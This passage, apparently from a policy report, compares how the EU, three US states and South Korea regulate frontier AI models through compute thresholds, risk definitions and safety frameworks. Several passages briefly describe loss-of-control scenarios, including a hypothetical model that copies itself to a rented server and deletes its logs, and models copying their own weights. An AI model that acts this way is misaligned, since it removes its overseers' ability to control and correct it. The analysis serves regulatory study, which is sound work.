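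A company can also count operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23 days.

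The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 8×10^24 operations might have used slightly more than the 10^25 threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission considers that number reasonably easy for providers to estimate, and developers know it before training. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists, so the results may arrive after the company has paid for training and announced a release date.

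Compute thresholds also exempt most small companies. A university group fine-tuning a modest model can easily tell that it is far below 10^26 operations, without asking a lawyer whether its work counts as "advanced".

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute thresholds blunt and argues for oversight based on how systems perform.

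### Where compute misleads

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation, even if the developer discards most of them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold. The Commission's rule is broader and includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards.

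Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^24 operations. The developer then has the model generate two trillion tokens of practice answers and trains it on them. Generating and training on these answers adds about 1.6×10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.06×10^25 and puts the model above the EU's threshold. A company that applied the formula only to its original data would wrongly conclude that its model was below the threshold.

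None of the regimes counts the computation a model uses to answer. A model that works for an hour can often solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

Distillation is probably a bigger gap. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the smaller model picks up abilities that were expensive to create. The European Commission does not count the computation used to train the stronger model toward the smaller model's total. A 70-billion-parameter model could learn from the trillion-parameter model in the table and remain below 10^25 operations, even though its abilities partly come from a training run of 1.8×10^26 operations.

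New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The rewritten act adopted California's definition, which does not explicitly cover distilled models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In the EU, the Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk.

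Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem, because each token passes through only a few of their many parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6×10^25 operations if it includes all the parameters, which is above the EU's threshold, and 3.3×10^24 if it includes only the active ones, which is well below. The lower figure is the better estimate of the arithmetic performed, and the Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. But if the lower figure is used, a developer can build a very capable model without coming near a threshold.

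Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If a threshold stays fixed, dangerous abilities will eventually appear in models below it. Growing budgets will also push more models above it, including some that are no longer exceptional. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require additional legislation. The European Commission can adjust its threshold more quickly, through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

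Thresholds also depend on training compute, which often only the developer knows. Several leading companies no longer publish how many parameters their models have or how much data they used, so outsiders have to estimate compute from chips and spending. An EU provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, but the Commission first has to discover the training run. American regulators may learn even less. The engrossed text of an Illinois bill requires a public report that includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute.

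### Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers could test what models can do instead of measuring the compute used to train them. The EU has partly taken this route, since its legal definition is based on capabilities and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But somebody would have to choose the tests, keep them up to date and decide which score brings a model under the law. Weak testing also misses capabilities, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to test thoroughly. And if the law covers only models found to have dangerous capabilities, every developer has to test its models to find out whether it has a duty to test them.

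A threshold based on the company removes the need to measure each model. Revenue is easy to audit, and large companies can afford compliance staff. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models while its revenue stays below $500 million. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company may also not face the heaviest duties until months after it releases the model that increased its revenue. New York's original test of compute spending would have covered the well-funded laboratory, but it would have given companies a reason to hide or divide their costs.

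Officials could also designate individual models. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that ten South Korean lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won proposed in August 2026 to let the state designate models that may seriously endanger national security or public safety. In the United States, according to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order creating a voluntary regime lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure for covered models. Designation can cover a dangerous model of any size. But officials have to know that the model exists and be willing to defend their choice, and developers cannot plan for a decision before it is made.

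The EU's combination of a compute threshold and Commission discretion seems the most sensible of the current designs. Developers can tell early and fairly clearly whether their model meets the threshold, and the Commission can add models below it or exempt models above it. This only works if the Commission looks for models below the threshold that should be covered. The American states have a simpler rule, but they can't correct its mistakes without changing the law.

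### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it a little further for their own purposes. A hospital software firm might fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on ten billion tokens of medical text. By the formula above, this takes about 2.4×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the original training.

The EU does not normally treat such a firm as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hospital firm, that would mean training on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens. If the firm does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3×10^24. A firm that modifies a very large model may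 therefore face a lower limit just because the original developer keeps its training compute secret.

A company that modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the limit must notify the Commission and take on the full risk management duties. For other models, its documentation only has to cover the modification. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

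The weakness of the one-third rule is that the amount of training is a poor guide to its purpose. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals so that it helps with cyberattacks may need very little compute. In principle, the Commission asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only indicative. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original training compute. A company that used less could reasonably complain if the Commission later applied a stricter test.

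The US state rule is harder to interpret than the EU's when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 7×10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 4×10^25. In the EU, the second company becomes a provider because it has used more than half of the original compute. In the US states, the compute counted toward the threshold includes "the original training run" and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts no matter who performed it, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the second company is a frontier developer. If only the second company's own compute counts, it is far below the threshold.

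Illinois's engrossed text supports counting only the company's own computing, since it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold. If the original developer's computing also counted, a student who fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.8×10^26 operations on a rented chip would become a frontier developer. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. That list does not mention further training, so it is still unclear whether companies that further train another company's model are covered.

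South Korea's rule depends on the kind of change as well as its size. According to Eichen, a company may become responsible if it retrains at least a third of the parameters (his text has "retaining", presumably a slip), changes the architecture, or fine-tunes the system in a way that alters its risks. A company can also become responsible by building the system into a high-impact use, such as medical care or lending. This rule would apply more readily than the EU's to the person who removes safeguards, provided the original system met the three conditions. It is also less predictable, since a company has to judge whether it has changed the risks.

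### Open-weight models

The EU exempts providers of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, from some requirements. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers lose the exemption if they charge for access, ban commercial use, or require companies with very many users to get an extra licence.

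None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk, so an open model trained with 3.8×10^25 operations has the same risk management duties as a closed one. The state laws do not distinguish open models either. In the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, to "deploy" a frontier model includes making it available to others for copying or modification, which fits an open release.

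The European Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, and it can require a provider to recall a model from the market. But neither a recall nor a filter that the provider adds later affects copies that people have already downloaded.

When a provider publishes a model's weights, managing the risks depends almost entirely on what it does before release. The Commission explains in its guidelines that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how risks will change when somebody modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train it. This implies that the effects of smaller modifications should be foreseeable. A provider that plans to publish weights should therefore assume that somebody will cheaply remove the model's refusals, and should test the model in that state, because no later measure will fix the problem if the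 model is too dangerous without its safeguards.

The Commission has not stated this as a rule, and developers of open models could object that it makes them responsible for other people's misuse. But if the rule does not apply, perhaps nobody would be responsible for the stripped version in the EU, because the person who made it will usually be far below the one-third limit.

### Developers in other countries

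Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so each regime would miss much of its target if it covered only local companies.

Coverage under the US state laws depends mainly on where a model is available. The RAISE Act covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and therefore practically every major frontier developer in the world. The revenue test also counts revenue from outside the US. According to 김, New York had begun to register covered companies by mid-November 2026.

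South Korea's law covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in the country. A company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if its total revenue in the previous year was at least one trillion won (roughly $680 million), if its AI services earned at least ten billion won (about $7 million), or if it averaged more than a million Korean users a day over three months. Shin & Kim add that a company must appoint one after being fined for ignoring a corrective order. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching in Korea.

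The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market includes offering access over the internet, uploading weights to a public repository or putting the model into an app sold in the EU. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

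A foreign developer can avoid becoming its model's provider by clearly and unequivocally ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. For example, a Chinese developer might publish the weights of a model trained with 3×10^25 operations under a licence that excludes the EU. If a small firm in Madrid built a chatbot on that model, the firm would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it did not train, using whatever information the developer had published.

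## Which risks must be managed

The laws differ in how specifically they define the risks that developers of covered models must manage. The EU defines them broadly, but also names four risks that companies following the Code of Practice always assess. The three US states set a minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, and list which causes count. South Korea's law barely defines the risks.

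### Systemic risk in the EU

The definition of "systemic risk" in the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, has three elements.

A risk that has to be managed must meet three conditions. First, it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the firms that build on the model to their users. A flaw that lets people extract weapons instructions easily meets the third condition, because every product built on the model may inherit it.

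The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. The harm does not have to come from a single event, so damage that builds up over years can count.

The word "specific" is the most open to dispute. Small, old models can write racist abuse, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, even if its own model writes it too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also favoured a strict reading, and their statement issued with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* urged the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

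### The four specified risks

The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must assess for every covered model, whatever else they find:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier to produce or much deadlier.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself elsewhere.
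- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

An earlier draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The final text moves it to a list of examples that providers only have to consider. MediaLaws also argued that the manipulation category was ambiguous and left a lot to the provider's judgment. That criticism still has some force, since advertising and election campaigns also try to change what large populations believe.

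### How a provider looks for other risks

A signatory also has to search for systemic risks beyond these four. It first lists possible risks to health, safety, security, rights or society, using research, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. The signatory then checks each risk against the three elements of the legal definition and considers features that make it worse, such as speed, irreversibility or the ability of a few people to cause great damage. For each risk that remains, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

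Suppose millions of teenagers use a model as a companion, and some become dependent on it. The Code mentions public mental health, so this risk belongs on the long list. The model's reach suggests a significant impact, and other firms may build companion apps on the same model. But the provider might drop the risk, arguing that weaker models also make people dependent. The AI Office could reply that advanced capabilities make conversations longer and more persuasive. Both positions are arguable, so the duty to search for other risks is much less strict than the duty to assess the four specified ones.

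### Catastrophic risk in the US states

California's definition is longer and more exact. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the full text.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a fixed threshold. The model does not have to be the only cause. The developer's work includes storing the model, so the developer has to consider how stolen weights might be used.

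The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or else damage or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A mid-2025 version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $900 million of data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, the loss would still be below the $1 billion threshold.

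The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

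A risk has to meet both the size test and the cause test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is.

SB 53's condition about human oversight excludes some serious cyberattacks. If a criminal gang closely directs a model while it breaks into hospital networks, the attack is not on the list of causes, even if hundreds of patients die. The attack probably is on the list if the gang gives one instruction and an AI agent does the rest. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a malicious use, without any condition about oversight. The EU's cyber offence category covers both attacks.

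SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore ignore the risk that its model repeats a chemistry textbook. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model collects scattered public facts, corrects the mistakes in them and answers questions about the result, since there may be no public source that offers the same help. The other two exclusions are for lawful activity of the federal government, and for harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

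New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word, including the exclusions and the rule on shares. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. New York's original bill had a stricter test of causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it. The 2026 rewrite dropped both conditions.

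For employee whistleblowers, California uses a second version of the definition that covers any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly kept a single definition, limited to frontier models.

The definition determines what a developer must assess and disclose. It does not determine who pays for damage, because SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.

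### South Korea's open wording

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers to manage risks and to monitor and respond to safety incidents, as ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* explains. The article doesn't list the risks or set a minimum level of harm, so developers of covered systems have little guidance on which risks matter. The draft decree mentioned the "degree of risk", but as a factor in deciding which systems to cover, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

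The Act's separate rules for high-impact AI are more specific and list sensitive uses, including energy supply, drinking water and student assessment. The government can add other uses that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The Stimson Center notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules.

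### Four test cases

The definitions concern risks, so the table below shows whether the developer in each case had to manage that kind of risk beforehand. The table is for a large developer whose model is covered everywhere. It leaves out South Korea because Article 32 has no threshold or list of causes that would distinguish the cases. If the ministry recognised the model as covered, the developer would probably have to manage all four risks.

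| Case | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent made with a model's help kills 40 people | Yes | Yes, if such an attack could foreseeably harm more than 50 | US: number of victims |
| Ten separate frauds cost $1.2 billion in total | Uncertain | Probably not | EU: link to advanced capabilities; US: single incident |
| A model slowly manipulates millions of users | Yes, if the manipulation is strategic | No | EU: strategic distortion; US: listed causes |
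| A model evades its developer's control but harms no one | Yes | Only if such an escape could foreseeably cause mass harm | US: size of the foreseeable harm |

In the nerve agent case, the US states count serious injuries together with deaths, so 11 injured survivors would bring the total to 51. Even without them, the developer could hardly claim that the risk was limited to 40 deaths, because an attack that killed 40 people in a quiet station might have killed several hundred at rush hour. If the attackers had used the model's advice to build an ordinary bomb, the state definitions would not apply however many people died. In the EU, a bomb is outside the four specified risks, but a provider might still have to consider it as a risk to public security.

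The frauds average $120 million each, far below the American threshold. If human criminals ran them, they also fail the cause test. The result might change if one unsupervised agent committed all ten after a single instruction. SB 53 does not define "single incident", and according to AGORA's text, courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so the Attorney General could then argue that the whole campaign was one incident. In the EU the total matters more than the number of events, and the Code lists economic security as an example of what to consider. But fraudsters do well enough with older models, so the provider could deny that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities.

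In a hypothetical manipulation case, a company tunes a companion app to shift its users' political views a little every week for two years. The Code's description fits this case closely because it mentions personalised targeting, long conversations and people who do not realise they are being influenced. It fits less well if nobody planned the effect and the model learned that flattery keeps people talking. It is then doubtful that the manipulation is "strategic", and the provider would have to identify the problem in its wider search for risks. The case meets almost none of the elements in the US state laws, because changed beliefs are neither injuries nor property damage, there is no single incident, and manipulation is not a listed cause.

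In the last case, a model copies itself to a rented server and deletes the logs, and staff shut it down two days later. The EU's loss-of-control category covers this directly. The US state laws list evading control as a cause, but they also require a foreseeable risk of mass harm. After such an escape, that risk would be hard to deny if the model is good at hacking, but the developer of a weak model might reasonably conclude that the worst outcome was a large server bill. Whether the developer must report the escape depends on separate definitions of reportable incidents.

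### Estimating harms that have not happened

All these definitions require somebody to judge how likely a disaster is. A car insurer can do this by counting accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted mass killings.

A few years without a catastrophic attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. If such attacks occurred at random, at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be e^-3, or about 5%. If the rate were one every ten years, the chance would be 74%. Three years without an attack therefore make a rate of one a year unlikely, but they barely help distinguish a rate of one every ten years from one every ten thousand. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but developers release stronger models every few months.

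Developers can instead divide a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, and experts put the chance of success at each, given success at the previous ones, somewhere between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 1 in 32, so a fivefold disagreement about each step becomes a disagreement of about 3,000-fold about the result. One expert may think that the main barrier is laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't teach, while another may think that a chatbot's help with troubleshooting removes much of that barrier. Tests on volunteers can narrow this dispute, but they don't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

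The European Commission's chapter allows for this uncertainty. It requires signatories to estimate both probability and severity, but a single label such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" is enough. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully assess, and tells providers to consider trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. This approach is sensible, but two providers with the same evidence could choose different labels, and the AI Office would struggle to prove either wrong.

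The American state laws do not attach a probability to the phrase "foreseeable and material". If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to 100,000 deaths, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, but the laws do not settle whether that risk is material. A developer can publicly say that its risk is negligible if it honestly and reasonably believes so. Many companies set their limits by what a model can do rather than by the probability of harm, partly because such probabilities are so uncertain.

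### Narrow or broad definitions

Supporters of narrow definitions stress clarity and cost. A company that knows which disasters the law covers can hire the right specialists and test for them, while an open-ended list may lead it to address every risk superficially. ITIF lists "broad definitions" among the structural flaws of South Korea's Act and warns that they could misdirect oversight and constrain innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that even California's narrow law drew complaints that it would burden developers.

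The American definition is less exact than it looks, though. Fifty people and $1 billion are precise figures, but a developer cannot predict whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55, and "material" is no clearer than the EU's "significant". The list of causes is mainly what narrows the law, and it may omit the next serious danger.

People who want broad definitions point to harms that are already happening. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks SB 53 addresses with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, South Korean civil-society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because they thought its definition of high-risk AI was too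 narrow.

When the governor signed the Illinois Act, state representative Daniel Didech said that the world had already seen "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The Act's definition would probably not cover either kind of event. Its listed causes do not include a shooting by a human, and an attack on a utility counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could cause harm on a huge scale.

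Defenders of the narrow laws can reply that other law already covers many present harms. Murder and fraud are crimes, discrimination is often illegal, and injured people can sue. Frontier laws add the most protection where a disaster would be too large to compensate people for afterwards. This is a good reason to leave bias and ordinary fraud to other statutes, but it does not justify excluding human-directed cyberattacks, which could kill just as many people as autonomous ones. The states could include these attacks by removing the human-oversight condition for cyberattacks, and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would still exclude small cases.

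## The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework

The EU's Code of Practice and the three US state laws require developers to set out in a safety framework how they will manage the risks the law covers. South Korea requires similar work from developers but does not require them to publish a document.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed requirements, with ten commitments in its chapter on safety and security. To see how the commitments fit together, suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is good at biology, and its staff worry that the model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. The company has signed the Code and also sells its models in the United States.

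### Writing the framework

Under the Code, the framework describes in general terms how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It defines risk tiers, lists the protections the company will need at each tier, and sets out who is responsible for what. The company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give its assumptions. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

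The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, that anyone may copy.

In the biology case, the framework bases its tiers on a trial in which volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to grow a virus. With only the internet, 10% succeed. The company sets its "high" tier at 30% success with the model's help, and its "critical" tier at 60%.

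### Analysing the risk

The company begins with information that does not depend on its own model, such as scientific papers, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. If virologists tell it that beginners mostly fail because they cannot work out what went wrong in an experiment, the company knows that its tests should cover troubleshooting as well as textbook questions. After threat modelling, it tests the model on the steps where help would matter most and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

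The company must complete this full assessment before release. During development, it can rely on quicker, mostly automated checks at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as each time training compute doubles. These checks help the company find dangerous abilities well before launch.

### Tiers and the safety margin

A company must set tiers for each of the four risks that the Code names. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

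In the trial, 24 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model's help. That is below the 30% tier, but a sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.08

so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. The model may already have crossed the threshold.

The Code requires a safety margin for such cases, to allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, improvements made after the test, and safeguards that users get around. Our company decided beforehand to treat any result above 20% as reaching the high tier, so its model needs the protections for that tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so another company could choose a margin of two percentage points and place the same model in the lower tier.

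OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks in February 2026. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but it activated the safeguards for that level.

### Safeguards

The Code requires safety measures that keep working when people deliberately attack them, but leaves the choice to the company. Its examples include the usual refusals, output filters and staged access, as well as filtering the training data.

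Suppose the company adds a filter for dangerous biology questions, and its red team gets a useful answer past the filter in 5 of 200 attempts, or 2.5%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.975^50) of succeeding at least once. Closing an account after ten blocked attempts would reduce that to about 22% per account, but an attacker can open new accounts. However, one useful answer is far from enough to build a weapon. The company should therefore judge its safeguards together, against a realistically persistent attacker.

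### Security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without these filters. The Code therefore requires a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that the company must be able to keep out. At a minimum, these include insiders, among them AI models that might copy their own weights, and a capable criminal group. The Code describes the group as roughly ten experienced professionals who start with attack infrastructure but no access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

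The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a company whose model could help make biological weapons would struggle to argue that no state would want the model.

Under the measures listed in the Code, the company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and checks at least every six months who has access. It also runs background checks on staff who could reach the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security duty does not apply to a model if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would have little to gain.

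### The decision to proceed

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

In the biology case, the company might restrict detailed virology help to laboratories it has checked, and find that the remaining risk meets its criteria. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining this, with a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how it made the decision. The company normally submits the report by the day of release, but if it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve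 the release.

### Responsibility and updates

The Code divides responsibility so that the people who build models are not the only ones monitoring the risks. A company can comply by giving oversight to a board committee and day-to-day risk management to executives such as the head of research. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

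This arrangement does not give the chief risk officer a veto. If the head of research wants to release the biology model and the risk officer objects, the Code does not specify whose decision stands. The company has to describe how it made the decision, so the AI Office could ask about the disagreement.

At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or near miss. Each time the company updates the framework, it must explain what changed and why in a changelog.

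A company must also update its Model Report when the report's reasoning no longer holds. If our company later lets the model search a database of laboratory protocols, that tool could raise the volunteers' success rate above 30%, or even above 60%. The company must finish a new full assessment before offering the tool to customers.

### What the US states and South Korea require

The texts reproduced by AGORA for California and by the Illinois General Assembly, together with New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, list the same ten subjects for a framework:

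- use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- measures to reduce risk
- review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased weights
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

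The states' requirements cover many of the same subjects as the Code, but they mostly require a description where the Code sets a standard. South Korea's lifecycle duty doesn't prescribe a format for tiers or for a decision to proceed.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers for the four named risks, including one not yet reached | Company describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds | No set format |
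| Acceptable risk | Company sets and justifies its criteria | Company does not have to state a level | No level set |
| Decision to release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Company describes its review before release | No separate release test |
| Weight security | Listed measures or equivalents | Company describes its practices | Not specified in Article 32 |
| Published | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, plus summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No duty to publish under Article 32 |
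| Sent to the regulator only | Full framework and Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Results of risk management |
| What the company may redact | In public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information; for the AI Office, only what national security law requires, and only in the Model Report | In published documents, trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or as other law requires | Not specified in Article 32 |
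| Changes | Yearly assessment, and changelog for every update | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Report within a month of a material change, under the draft notice |

The public can expect to see more of a developer's framework in California than in the EU, although the EU's regulator sees more of it than California's does. A Californian developer that redacts its framework must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but it does not have to send that version to the state. New York's regulator may make rules that require companies to send it their frameworks, and in Illinois, outside auditors get the unredacted text. Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies.

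SB 53 would require our biology company to publish its 30% tier, or at least explain how it sets the tier, and then follow its own rules. But its framework would not need to include a safety margin, a forecast of future capabilities or a justification for accepting the risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

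### No regime fixes the acceptable risk

A competitor could build an equally capable model but set its high tier at 50% rather than 30%. If its trial result were also 24%, it would release the model without the filter or the checks on laboratories. Both companies would be following their frameworks, and no US state law would let a regulator object that 50% is too high.

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. Aircraft designers, for instance, have to show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner is extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. None of the five regimes sets a similar limit for general-purpose AI.

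The EU comes closest to a check on how much risk a company chooses to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers set this level themselves, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This is only partly convincing, because a company may update its framework at any time. However, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, and a change just before a release would look suspicious.

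The AI Office can also question the criteria. Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, and the Code requires each framework to be at least state of the art. If most developers set their tiers near 30%, a company that chose 50% would need a good explanation. But if all of them chose 50%, comparing them would not help the AI Office question that choice.

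There are good reasons not to write a numerical risk limit into law yet. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-assisted attack can differ by a factor of thousands, so a legal limit of, for example, one in a million per year would mostly reward the company with the most optimistic estimate. A developer could keep adjusting its assumptions until its estimate fell below the limit.

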